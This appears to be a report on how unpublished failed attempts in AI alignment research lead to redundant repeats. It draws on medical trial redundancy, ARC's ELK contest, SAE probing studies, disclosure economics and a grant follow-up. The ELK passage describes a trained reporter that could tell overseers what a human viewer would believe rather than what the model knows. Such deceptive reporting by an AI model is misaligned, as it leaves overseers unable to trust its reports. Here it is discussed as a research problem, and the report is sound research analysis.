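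But if one competent failure would be enough to end the project, the second parallel attempt is harder to defend. It adds only a 5% chance of success, which is worth 3 months of work, but it takes 4. To justify it, getting the result sooner would have to be worth at least another month. Alternatively, if the teams knew about each other, they could agree to use different SAEs and layers so that they would be less likely to fail for the same reason.

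Training can justify a repeat with little chance of success. Lee argues that experienced researchers are valuable partly because they have built their judgment on years of failed attempts. Suppose a student knows that Ines's detector failed but wants to rebuild it to learn how SAEs work. If Ines's attempt was competent and the student's chance of success with a workable idea is 0.2, the four-month project is worth only about 1.3 months in expected success. Training that no other project offers would have to make up the other 2.7 months, which is unlikely because an untried idea would teach most of the same skills. A two-week exercise with Ines's code is easier to justify because it takes much less time and the student can check each step against a known answer.

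New tools sometimes justify retrying an old idea, but people can always claim that they do, especially in AI, where there is a new model every few months. *Evidence of surgical outcomes fluctuates over time* points out that the evidence on an operation can change as equipment, technique and surgeons' skills improve. The hard case for Ines's detector is a retry with a newer SAE that reproduces the network's activity more accurately. The better accuracy would matter if her SAE had lost the information needed to recognise unfamiliar lies, but it might not help at all if the information was there but spread over hundreds of features. Unless the new tool removes a cause of the earlier failure, the team is only repeating the old attempt, so it should say which cause the tool removes and test that first.

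### Redundancy measured in medicine

Medical researchers have measured redundancy on a large scale because they often run many trials of the same treatment and count the same outcomes. In their two best-known cases, aprotinin and statins, investigators kept testing drugs that already had strong evidence that they worked. These cases show how a field can establish that a question is settled and how much work may follow anyway, but because they involve repeated successes, they do not show how often researchers repeat failures.

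The main method is cumulative meta-analysis. A meta-analysis combines the results of similar trials into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise trials. In a cumulative meta-analysis, researchers add the trials in date order, recalculating the estimate each time. They can then see what the pooled evidence showed at any given date and which trials came later. The estimate is often an odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the treatment.

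Fergusson and colleagues (2005) applied the method to aprotinin, a drug that limits bleeding during heart surgery. According to Clarke and colleagues, the first trial, with 22 patients in 1987, gave an odds ratio of 0.03 for needing a blood transfusion, which later trials showed to be far too optimistic. By the twelfth trial, in June 1992, about 2,500 patients had taken part and the estimate had risen to 0.25. Investigators kept publishing trials for another ten years, for a total of 64 with more than 8,000 patients. The final odds ratio was 0.34, still a clear reduction in transfusions.

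These results were published, but few investigators used them. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, a page for general readers, gives Fergusson's figures on citations. The share of relevant earlier trials that new reports cited fell from a high of 33% to 10%. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, and none cited the existing systematic reviews. Publishing results was not enough to prevent repeated trials, so publishing alignment failures may not be enough to prevent repeated attempts.

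In *Effect of redundant clinical trials from mainland China evaluating statins in patients*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2021) found 2,577 trials in mainland China that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with a placebo or no treatment in people with coronary artery disease. Chinese guidelines had strongly recommended statins for these patients since spring 2007. The researchers allowed a year for the news to spread and counted a trial as redundant if it started or was still recruiting after that year. By this definition, 2,045 trials (79%) were redundant.

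The redundant trials put 101,486 patients in control groups without statins. Only 360 of these trials reported heart attacks, deaths and similar events, but Jia and colleagues estimate that in those 360 alone, the lack of statins led to 3,470 extra events, including 559 deaths. Many trials would still be redundant with a different cutoff date. With a grace period of five years instead of one, the number would be 1,478. With the dates at which cumulative meta-analysis first showed a benefit, 2002 and 2004, it rises to 2,356.

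In a 2023 follow-up, *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials among patients with ST segment elevation*, Jia, Liang and colleagues looked at four standard treatments for a severe type of heart attack. They found that 775 of 983 trials in mainland China were redundant, again 79%. None of the five American trials was redundant, but five are too few for a useful comparison.

### Why the label can be wrong

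Statins are an unusually clear case, because 2,573 of the 2,577 trials reached the same conclusion. Early results are often less reliable. Clarke and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses and found examples of early benefits that shrank or disappeared and, less often, of early negative results that later trials overturned. They cite a study by Herbison and colleagues in which it took a median of four trials to come within 10% of the final estimate. Herbison and colleagues could not predict which estimates would keep changing.

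A trial can also be redundant for one question and useful for another. Rosén (2009) accepts in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses on small randomised controlled trials* that the later aprotinin trials probably added nothing on blood loss, but says that the effect on deaths was still open. In the large BART trial (*A Comparison of Aprotinin and Lysine Analogues in High-Risk Cardiac Surgery*), 6.0% of patients on aprotinin died within 30 days, compared with 3.9% and 4.0% on two alternative drugs. The manufacturer's product left the world market in October 2007. Hébert, Fergusson and colleagues (2014) discuss that decision in *Regulatory decisions pertaining to aprotinin may be putting patients at risk*, part of a dispute over later rulings by regulators.

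This does not justify most of the 52 trials that followed the twelfth. None of the randomised trials that Rosén examined was large enough to detect a difference in deaths, and only 7 of 51 had set out to study deaths. Because they shared this weakness, their agreement that aprotinin was safe was weaker evidence than their number suggests. David Henry, who led the review that Rosén criticised, replied that combining small trials is how to study rare outcomes, and that the pooled comparison with placebo still showed no extra deaths. But he agreed that the trials might have under-reported deaths.

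Researchers also disagree about a third case, which textbooks have used to illustrate waste. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, reduced deaths after a heart attack. According to Clarke and colleagues, 25 later trials with 34,542 patients hardly changed the estimate. In the preprint *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (2024), Boesen and Gluud argue that the early trials should not have been pooled, because some compared the drug with heparin and others with glucose or no treatment, and they counted deaths over periods from three weeks to six months. Checking for significance after every trial also makes a false positive more likely. They conclude that the two largest later trials were justified.

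They also show that the answer depends heavily on the standard of evidence. For tranexamic acid, another drug against bleeding, all 128 trials together were conclusive, but the two that had been registered in advance with a stated main outcome were far from conclusive. As Boesen and Gluud acknowledge, anyone who wants to run another study can usually find a reason to set the earlier ones aside.

### Why alignment rarely allows the same test

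Alignment results are usually even harder to combine than the streptokinase trials because they differ more. Google DeepMind's team tested SAEs on harmful requests, Kantamneni and colleagues used a range of other classification tasks, and Ines worked on lies. Each project may use a different model, SAE and score. A five-point gap in accuracy on one task has no obvious equivalent in another, and averaging the two would not estimate anything in particular.

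Alignment researchers also have few attempts at the same idea to combine. The aprotinin estimate took twelve trials to settle, while an alignment idea may get two or three attempts before people lose interest. Heart patients changed little between 1992 and 2002, but a method that fails on one generation of language models may behave differently on the next. And no body in alignment issues guidelines like those of the Chinese cardiologists, which Jia and colleagues used to set their cut-off date.

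Pooling could work when several teams run the same comparison on a shared benchmark with the same measure. Elsewhere, people have to judge redundancy idea by idea. They can state their estimates of *p*, of how capable the earlier teams were, and of which causes of failure those teams shared. Two reviewers who disagree about a proposed repeat would then know which estimate they disagree about.

### The case for repeating anyway

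The best argument for repeating failed attempts is that people give up on good ideas too easily. If a competent team has an even chance of making a workable idea succeed, a field that stops after one failure loses half of its workable ideas. If the first to try are usually novices with *d* = 0.2, it loses 80%. A public report may make this worse, because it discourages everyone who reads it and not just the fellow whose attempt failed. In medicine, Clarke and colleagues found few early negative results that later trials overturned, and they suggest that such results may have discouraged anyone from trying again.

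Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, made the argument precise with computer simulations in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007, online 2022). The simulated scientists choose between competing methods without knowing which is better. Each uses the method that currently looks best, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If everyone hears from everyone, a few unlucky results can lead the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. When scientists hear from fewer colleagues, some keep using the better method for longer and may find out that it works. Zollman found that such communities can be more reliable, although they take longer to agree.

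*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) uses the history of stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 Palmer looked for bacteria in the stomachs of about 1,000 patients and found none, but his method could not detect the species that causes ulcers. On the usual account, most researchers then abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Warren and Marshall revived it in the 1980s. Historians disagree about how much Palmer's study was to blame, but if the usual account is right, a widely read negative result held back a correct idea for about thirty years. A few researchers who had never heard of Palmer's result might have reached the correct idea sooner.

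High stakes raise the value of repeating a failed attempt, but they also raise the value of whatever else the team could do. If a working lie detector were worth 300 months of ordinary research instead of 60, a fourth attempt would be worth about 4.5 months even after three independent competent failures, which is still more than the time it would take. People who believe that alignment decides whether advanced AI turns out well may therefore think that few attempts at a promising idea are redundant. The fourth attempt would still have to be worth more than trying a new idea that might solve the same problem.

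The benefit Zollman found in less communication disappears under other settings of the model, according to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (online 2022). Zollman also found that limited information and extreme beliefs can each keep a community of scientists from settling too early, but that a community with both never reached agreement. Alignment may be close to that combination, since its researchers often hold strong views about which agenda is promising and hear little about what has failed. Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a variety of approaches in use can also delay agreement on a successful theory.

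More importantly, scientists in Zollman's sparse networks miss both good and bad results from distant colleagues, whereas the file drawer removes mainly bad ones. The model by Nissen and colleagues includes this bias, and in it a community that publishes too few negative results often comes to accept false claims as fact. Leaving failures unreported may keep researchers working on a good idea after an unlucky start, but it also keeps them working on dead ends, which are four times as common in the illustrative numbers.

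The scientists in Zollman's model also drop a method as soon as another looks better. A team that has read about Ines's failure can instead recognize that one novice attempt is weak evidence, try again with a different SAE, and skip the layers she tested. A team that doesn't know about her attempt might choose something different, but it could just as easily start with the same public SAE and the same obvious layer. Its one advantage is that it won't copy her assumptions about what a lie detector should look like. A funder can get much of that benefit by asking the second team to write down its own design before reading her report.

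## How newcomers and grantees come to repeat abandoned ideas

Ines wrote no report, so the two students who rebuild her lie detector eleven months later have no account of her work to read. Each step they take is reasonable given the information they have, so telling newcomers to be more diligent would prevent few repeats.

### How a sensible team repeats a failure

The students want to detect when a chat model is lying, a problem that is easy to state. They have taken much the same introductory courses as Ines and can download the same SAEs, so they have the same first idea, that one of the features might represent deception. Ideas that anyone with standard training would think of are the most likely to be repeated.

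Next they search and find papers on SAEs and papers on lie detection but none that combine the two, which is also what they would find if nobody had tried. Newcomers learn to look for gaps in the literature, so Ines's silence makes the idea more attractive to them.

Only Ines, her mentor and the people at one team meeting know what happened, and the students have never heard of them, so they don't know whom to ask. Better-known researchers also keep a lot to themselves. Sam Marks, who works on interpretability, criticised the choice of test tasks in a discussion of Google DeepMind's 2025 post on SAEs. He added that he should probably write more in public, "instead of leaving my thoughts in cranky google doc comments and slack messages". A member of the DeepMind team replied that they would welcome suggestions for better tasks. If a well-connected team lacked that advice, two students in another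 city are unlikely to have it.

Even people who try to ask can fail to get an answer. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* approached several people at MIRI, which had by then given up its main research programme, but none was available. The interviews were about strategy, so this is only indirect evidence about failed experiments.

Asking would usually be worth the effort. Suppose writing to a few people takes two days and has a one in five chance of turning up a failure that would save 60 working days. Asking then saves 12 days on average for the two spent. But replies may take several weeks of a four-month fellowship, and the students want a first result to show their mentor within a month. Grantees may have named the detector in their application and feel bound to build it. By the time an answer arrives, much of the work it could have saved may already be done.

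The students' detector then performs worse than a linear probe. They turn to a smaller question, as Ines did. They don't publish the failed result, so a third team will find the same gap in the literature.

If each team that fails publishes a report with probability *r*, and a report stops all later attempts, a dead end attracts 1/*r* attempts on average. The reporting rate for null results in the first TESS study was between 21% and 35%. Nobody has measured the rate in alignment, but if it were the same, a dead end would attract about three to five attempts before the first report. Some of these attempts may be worth making, but the later teams would plan theirs without knowing that others had failed.

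### Where someone could intervene

A public report can stop the students from repeating an abandoned idea if they find it when they search and recognise their own idea in it. Smith and colleagues did not think their SAE results were a good fit for a paper and published them as an informal post, which a search limited to academic papers could miss.

A mentor can intervene earlier, when the idea first comes up in conversation, and explain what went wrong in more detail than most reports would. But mentors can warn only about failures they have heard of, and a warning as vague as Neel Nanda's "cursed" may not deter anyone.

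Grant reviewers see a project's plan before anyone has spent money on it. They may also have earlier grantees' applications and final reports, which outsiders cannot search. With the earlier grantee's permission, a reviewer who remembers a similar project could put the applicants in touch with that grantee and ask them what they would do differently, instead of rejecting the application. This works only if the funder asked earlier grantees what had failed and kept their answers where reviewers can search them.

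These safeguards depend on each other. Suppose that without a report, the students' search stops no repeats, mentors stop 10% of them and reviewers stop 5% of the rest, so about 86% go ahead. Now suppose a findable report lets the search stop 40%. If mentors and reviewers stop the same shares as before, 51% go ahead. If they also read the report, and mentors then stop 30% of the repeats that reach them and reviewers stop 20%, only 34% go ahead. In this illustration, about a third of the report's benefit comes through mentors and reviewers.

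### A contest with published dead ends

The best evidence of what happens when dead ends are public comes from a contest run in early 2022 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. ARC offered prizes for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), or getting a model to report what it knows.

ARC's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a given action, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. ARC wants a reporter that translates the predictor's internal information into answers, but training might instead produce one that gives the answer a person watching the video would give. Both reporters give the same answers whenever people judge the video correctly, so ordinary training examples don't distinguish between them. Their answers differ when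 a thief has stolen the diamond and made the camera show it in place.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave newcomers who entered its ELK contest an unusually clear account of what had failed. It had already published a report on its own attempts, with a counterexample to every training strategy it had thought of. The contest rules, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, listed the features of these counterexamples and required a winning strategy to survive all of them. Entrants could also email an outline and, if ARC had time, learn whether it was likely to qualify.

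ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Several submissions contained ideas or counterexamples new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had also considered. ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Its summary sorts about 90% of them into nine main strategies and seven smaller groups, an average of about 11 proposals each, although ARC did not publish the number in each group.

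One popular strategy, rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, shows how people arrive at the same idea. If a diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another, but the video is identical, a reporter that imitates a human viewer gives the same answer in both worlds, while a faithful translator gives different answers. Rewarding variation therefore seems natural. But a reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers and describe any world that fits the video, so its answers vary without being true. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

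In its summary, ARC also refers back to its earlier objections when discussing at least three other groups of proposals: to limit which parts of the predictor the reporter uses, to train AI assistants for the human judges, and to add or protect sensors.

The number of entrants who repeated a published dead end is harder to estimate. The 165 proposals without a full prize make up 84% of the total, but the true share of repeats is probably lower. Entrants could submit several proposals and did not get a separate prize for each. ARC also said that its standards had varied and that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. Some of the approaches it had "considered" may never have appeared in its report.

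The contest shows that many people converge on the same ideas, and that some propose an idea even after others have published an objection to it. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary research, because ARC was paying people to try and did not want only new ideas. The convergence also includes both repeats of ARC's earlier work and simultaneous duplicates among the entrants, who could not see each other's submissions. Reports of past failures cannot prevent simultaneous duplicates. To limit them, if several people submitted a similar idea, ARC might post it with a counterexample while the contest was still open, and later entries would have to address the counterexample.

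Comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals* suggest why publication did not prevent more repeats. One reader, who cited the report by page number, proposed rewarding the AI for using concepts that people understand. ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered this. Another commenter explained that the most accurate predictor might use concepts people cannot follow, so a developer who insisted on understandable concepts could lose to a competitor who did not. The report included this objection, but under the heading "Gradient descent is more efficient than science", and readers had to work out that it applied. Someone else saw that the thread had grown from 66 comments to over a hundred, and decided to "just post" and hope not to repeat anyone.

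Experts can also be too quick to recognise an old idea. After the results came out, one prizewinner disputed the counterexample that seemed to have kept another of their proposals to an honourable mention. Someone replying for ARC admitted they had misremembered the proposal and perhaps misunderstood it, then raised a different objection. The two were still clarifying details several messages later. A busy mentor or reviewer who says "people have tried that" could make the same mistake, and a newcomer is less likely to argue. Naming the earlier attempt would reduce that risk because the newcomer could compare the two ideas.

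### Early results on probes and sparse autoencoders

The thread in which Marks commented contains a second possible case. In April 2025, a participant in the 2023 MATS programme wrote that researchers had long underrated simple baselines, and that some of the programme's results on them should probably have received more attention. The participant said these results had appeared only as one figure in a larger paper on representation engineering, and might have done better as a separate paper.

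The results were easier to find than this suggests. The comment links to *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* (2023), a forum post with full results and code. The post compares several simple ways of finding directions in a language model's internal activity that track how pleasant a described situation is. Each direction is a pattern of activity that researchers can measure, add or remove. The data were pairs of sentences in which one situation was better than the other.

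A linear probe identified the better sentence about 83% of the time. Subtracting the model's activity on the word "Hate" from its activity on "Love" gave a direction that needed no training data and reached about 78%. Random directions reached about 60%. But adding the probe's direction to the model's later layers changed the tone of the generated text less reliably than most other directions did. Removing it made almost no difference, because a new classifier could still recover the information. Removing the direction between the average activity for worse sentences and the average for better ones worked much better.

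The post supports the claim that researchers had useful results on baselines in 2023, but the comment goes further than the post in saying that a probe's direction cannot be used for steering at all. The evidence that anyone wasted time because the results got little attention is anecdotal, and the comment names no project that repeated them. Google DeepMind's team did not repeat them either, because the 2023 comparison left out SAEs, which were very new at the time.

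A follow-up from the next MATS cohort is closer to a true repeat. In *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, from November 2023, a researcher with the same mentor tested whether SAE features made it easier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. In two small language models, classifiers trained on the features consistently did worse than classifiers trained on the models' raw activity. The researcher called the results negative, published the code and dropped plans to test SAEs for steering and removal.

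Fifteen months later, Kantamneni and colleagues asked much the same question with 113 datasets and larger models, and reached a similar answer. They write in their introduction that there are surprisingly few negative results on SAEs in practical tasks. They say they know of only two, and the 2023 post is not one of them. The post would be easy to overlook because its title gives the topic but not the outcome.

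Yet ignorance is probably not the explanation. A commenter called SenR had tried out the 2023 code and found that, in one layer, the same two SAE features were the only ones active on any of the reviews, so the classifier had almost no information to use. The username suggests Sen Rajamanoharan, who later co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues and the Google DeepMind post. If it was him, at least one member of the later team knew about the earlier failure and had good reason to think it proved little. The researchers may have thought a small blog experiment was too weak to cite.

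The documents show that people asked the question again, but it is barely plausible that they did so because they had missed the earlier answer. The repeat was not redundant, because it used better SAEs and stronger baselines and tested the idea in many more settings. Still, a newcomer who relied on the paper's introduction would not learn that someone had got a negative result in 2023.

### Why first-hand accounts are rare

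Researchers seldom describe learning too late that others had abandoned their idea. Many never find out, because the earlier team left no record of its work. Those who do find out would have to write up a slightly embarrassing failure of their own.

The accounts people do publish are mostly about their own neglected work. Another commenter in the thread with Marks wrote that the SAE literature had come after their own 2019 and 2020 work on related methods. The commenter still recommends the method, so this anecdote is a claim to have been first rather than an account of an abandoned idea.

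*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (2025) reports that the researchers were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that the advantage disappeared each time they worked hard to find a strong baseline. The 2023 participants had already argued for better comparisons, though the 2025 researchers do not present their lesson as a repeat. Teams may therefore repeat each other's mistakes in method more often than whole projects, and a list of failed ideas would not catch that kind of repetition.

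The lack of accounts is weak evidence about how common repeats are. A funder could find out more easily than any researcher by asking grantees at the end of a project whether they had come across an earlier attempt, when they found it, and what they would have changed had they known about it at the start.

### The case that rediscovery is cheap and instructive

Some people regard rediscovery as a normal part of learning to do research. They think a newcomer who pursues an obvious idea and sees it fail learns to recognise bad ideas in a way that reading cannot teach. ARC designed its contest partly on this basis. A major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and ARC was willing to pay for ideas it had already had.

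Some entrants did report benefits. One commented on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that they had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends but had picked up a few basics of modern machine learning. A prizewinner who had been on the forum for about a month said that the award made them want to try harder. The *Takeaways* post is also some evidence of a benefit, because its authors say that they "personally learned" the importance of strong baselines. Advice to use strong baselines was not new in 2025, but they seem to have needed the experience to take it seriously.

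All of this evidence is anecdotal. People who enjoyed the contest or won something were more likely to comment. Nobody seems to have compared newcomers who rediscovered dead ends with newcomers who read about them first.

The contest also took unusually little work per idea tested. If each entry took 25 hours (an illustrative figure), all 197 would have taken about 31 months of full-time work, about as much as eight four-month fellowships like Ines's. Entrants could test a strategy by thinking of a case in which it would fail, whereas Ines had to train SAEs and run experiments.

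Entrants also had a good chance of learning why they had failed. ARC offered to comment on outlines, answered questions and published the main objections to each family of proposals. Ines's successors get a low score and have three weeks to find another topic. They may never learn whether the idea, the SAE or their own code was at fault, and without knowing that, they can't do much to improve their judgement.

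Letting newcomers rediscover things is therefore easiest to justify for short exercises that end with an explanation. A mentor who has a report of the earlier failure can give that explanation more easily.

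## What silence about a project tells funders and researchers

The effect of silence about a project depends on whether anyone notices it, so it is too simple to say, as people who worry about unreported failures often do, that silence passes for success. A funder who paid for a project and has heard nothing since can treat that as a bad sign, but one who judges an agenda by its published results doesn't see the silent projects, so they can't lower that funder's opinion of the agenda.

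### A project the funder knows about

In a made-up example, 30 of 100 projects as speculative as Ines's lie detector succeed, and researchers report 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The public hears about 27 successes and 14 failures, and nothing about the other 59 projects. Only 3 of those 59 succeeded, so a funder who hears nothing about a project should lower their estimate of its chance of success from 30% to about 5%.

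The general rule uses odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − reporting rate of successes) / (1 − reporting rate of failures).

Here the starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by the fraction, 0.1/0.8 or 0.125, lowers the odds to about 0.054, which is a probability of about 5%.

When researchers report successes more often than failures, silence about a project is evidence that it failed. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how reliably they report successes. If they report only half of their successes, 15 successes and 56 failures go unreported, so an unreported project has a 21% chance of having succeeded. The reporting rate for failures matters much less. If researchers report 90% of successes, that chance stays between 4% and 8% for any failure reporting rate from zero to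 50%.

The TESS survey experiments give a rough idea of realistic rates, though only by analogy. If silence means that the researchers wrote no paper, the rates that Franco and colleagues found would lower a 30% chance of success to about 3%. If it means only that no journal published the work, the chance would fall to about 17%, because many strong results also went unpublished. A funder who has checked only the journals should therefore draw a weaker conclusion than one who has also searched for drafts and asked the researchers.

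### When it is too early to tell

Silence may also mean that the work isn't finished. Three months into a four-month fellowship, Ines would have published nothing even if her detector had worked. The table shows how a silent project's chance of success changes as reports come in, assuming that reports of successes and failures appear equally fast and that researchers eventually report 20% of failures.

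| Share of eventual reports already public | If researchers eventually report 90% of successes | If they eventually report 50% of successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| A quarter | 26% | 28% |
| Half | 21% | 26% |
| Three quarters | 14% | 24% |
| All | 5% | 21% |

Most of the drop in the middle column comes late. A funder who gives up on a silent project halfway through would be acting on a drop from 30% to 21%.

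Successes may also take longer to report than failures. A team whose method works has reason to extend it and test it on more models before writing it up, while a team whose method fails can post a short note the next week. If 80% of the eventual failure reports but only 30% of the eventual success reports appear within a year, a project that has reported nothing by then still has a 27% chance of success.

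The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays for work on AI safety and other risks to humanity's future, faced this problem when it considered supporting Robert Miles again. Miles makes videos about AI safety. In the fund's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues counted it against him that he had released no new videos in the past year. He then released a very long one, which partly explained the gap. A researcher with a slow project can look just as unproductive from outside.

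### An agenda judged by its published results

An observer who looks only at the published results of the 100 projects sees 27 successes and 14 failures, so the agenda appears to succeed 66% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Calculating the success rate from the known projects alone is enough to produce this error, even if the observer doesn't assume that any silent project succeeded.

This error depends on a different fraction, the reporting rate of successes divided by the reporting rate of failures. Here it is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the odds of success in the published record are 4.5 times the true odds. A field's record can therefore be very misleading even though silence about any one of its projects means almost nothing.

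Suppose an agenda has 1,000 projects and the same 30% success rate, but its researchers report only 9% of successes and 2% of failures. The public again sees 27 successes and 14 failures, an apparent success rate of 66%. But 273 of the 959 unreported projects succeeded, so a funder who hears nothing about a project should lower their estimate of its chance of success only from 30% to 28%. An observer who sees only the published results cannot tell whether they come from the agenda with 100 projects or the one with 1,000.

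A complete list of projects would show how many have gone silent. A funder who knows that 27 of 100 projects worked and 59 have gone silent can at least say that the success rate lies between 27% and 86%, depending on how many of the 59 worked. Students choosing a topic rarely have such a list, and a funder usually has one only for its own grants.

The opposite mistake is to count every silent project as a failure. With the first set of reporting rates, this lowers the estimated success rate only slightly, from the true 30% to 27%. But if researchers report only half of their successes, the estimate falls to 15%, half the true rate. We discuss how to adjust an agenda's record without making either mistake later in this report.

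### An idea with no published attempts

Researchers often don't know whether anyone has tried an idea at all. The two students were drawn to the SAE lie detector by a gap in the literature, but that gap is also mild evidence against the idea, which is so obvious that others may have tried it and not reported that it failed.

In the earlier illustration, 20% of ideas like the detector can work, and a competent team has a 50% chance of success with one that can. Assume that at most one such team has tried each idea, and that teams report 90% of successes and 20% of failures. If half of all such ideas have been tried, finding no report on an idea lowers the chance that it can work from 20% to 17%. If the idea is so obvious that there is a 90% chance someone has tried it, the chance that it can work falls to 13%. For an idea that nobody else is likely to have thought of, it stays close to 20%.

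If the students hear that a competent team finished work on the detector some time ago and never reported anything, the chance that the idea can work drops to 12%, almost as low as the 11% that would follow from a published failure. Silence after a finished attempt can therefore be nearly as discouraging as a negative result. It is far less useful for planning, because although the students know whom to ask, they still don't know which SAE the team used or whether it compared the detector with a linear probe.

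### Why hiding bad news should backfire

If sensible readers treat silence as bad news, people with moderately good news have a reason to share it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that this incentive can, in theory, lead people to disclose nearly all their private information.

Suppose every finished project has a score from 1 to 5, each equally likely. A researcher can prove the score to a funder or stay silent, but cannot lie, and wants the funder's estimate to be as high as possible. If everyone stayed silent, the funder would assume the average, 3, so researchers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by revealing their scores. Once they do, the funder knows that a silent project scored at most 3 and assumes an average of 2, so researchers with a 3 reveal theirs too. The funder's estimate for silent projects then drops to 1.5, which makes it worth revealing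 a 2. Only researchers with a 1 are left with no reason to reveal their score, and the funder correctly takes silence to mean a 1.

This argument holds only if the audience knows the researcher has something to reveal. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that otherwise some bad news stays hidden, because the audience cannot tell a person who is withholding information from one who has none.

For example, suppose five of ten projects are unfinished, with an expected score of 3, and the other five are finished, with one at each score from 1 to 5. If the researchers with a 1 and a 2 stay silent, the funder sees seven silent projects with an average score of 18/7, or about 2.6. Those two researchers are better off staying silent because the funder can't tell their projects from the unfinished ones, while the researcher with a 3 is better off reporting it. The funder's estimate of 2.6 is correct on average,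 but it is too high for the two failures and too low for the unfinished projects.

As more projects finish, it gets harder for researchers to hide a bad result by staying silent. If ten projects have finished, two at each score, and only one hasn't, the funder can infer that a silent project scores about 1.7 on average. Researchers with a 2 would then reveal it, and only those with a 1 would stay silent. A funder who knows when each project was supposed to end can therefore learn more from silence than one who doesn't. This is harder with alignment projects than with most, because people extend them, merge them with others or, like Ines, change the question before the end.

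The effort of writing a report also weakens the pressure to disclose. If that effort is equivalent to losing 1.2 points, a researcher who reveals a 2 is left with 0.8. A researcher who stays silent is left with at least 1, so they stay silent however suspicious the funder is. Most of the reasons researchers give for not writing up failures concern this effort.

### Whether audiences are suspicious enough

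Even when people have something to reveal and can do so easily, the argument works only if the audience thinks through what silence implies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple laboratory game of the same type. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed about each other.

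Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although the theory predicts that they would disclose almost everything. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about the information they hadn't seen, unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding bad news was a sensible response.

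Using the scores above, suppose that researchers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, so silent projects average 1.5, but the funder guesses 2.5. A researcher with a 2 gains half a point by staying silent, and so has no reason to disclose. The funder still thinks silent projects are worse than average. The experiment likewise supports the claim that people draw too weak a conclusion from silence, which is a smaller error than mistaking it for success.

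Feedback seems to matter, and funders of alignment research get little of it. A receiver in a laboratory game can play many rounds and learn the true answer after each, but a funder learns what became of a silent project only if someone goes back to check, perhaps years later. Meanwhile, new applications keep arriving. The Long-Term Future Fund received an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). Unlike the receiver, though, a funder can ask the researcher directly, and it can refuse to consider a new application until it has an answer.

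Receivers in the experiment could also see when a sender stayed silent. Someone who judges an agenda by its papers has no such cue to be suspicious, because nothing shows that a project is missing. The error people make about whole agendas is therefore probably at least as large as the under-reaction that Jin and colleagues found.

### What an outsider could learn about 23 grants

In 2021, Nuño Sempere made the one direct attempt to find out what silence meant for a set of grants in this field. His *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* covers what became of the projects that the Long-Term Future Fund supported in November 2018 and April 2019. All the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. For each one, Sempere briefly searched Google and two forums where people in the field post their work. He contacted few people because contacting more would have made the exercise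 much more expensive. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Funding | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
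| Total | 23 | $803,650 | |

A quick search found almost no trace of six of the grants, which made up about a quarter of the total number and more than a third of the money. These six averaged about $48,000 each, compared with $30,000 for the others.

The fund's success rate depends heavily on these six grants. Of the 17 grants that Sempere could judge, 11 (65%) met or exceeded expectations. If all six failed, the share falls to 48%, and if all six succeeded, it rises to 74%. Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, but doesn't say which categories he counted.

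He first took the lack of information as a sign of failure. He then followed up on some of the grants and found that several grantees had apparently produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. He doesn't say how many grants this applied to, so readers can't calculate a reporting rate from his work. But his findings suggest that the reporting rate for successes, as measured by a quick search, was well below 90%. The 21% estimate in the first illustration may therefore be a better guide to such grants than the 5% estimate.

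These figures don't measure failure in alignment research, because the fund supported many kinds of work, and neither of the two grants that Sempere describes in detail was for research. One paid for Robert Miles's videos, which did better than expected. The other kept open a community centre in Moscow for people interested in reasoning and in doing good effectively. The centre's website was in Russian, which made the grant hard for Sempere to evaluate, but when he wrote to the organiser he got a detailed reply, and he judged the grant as successful as expected.

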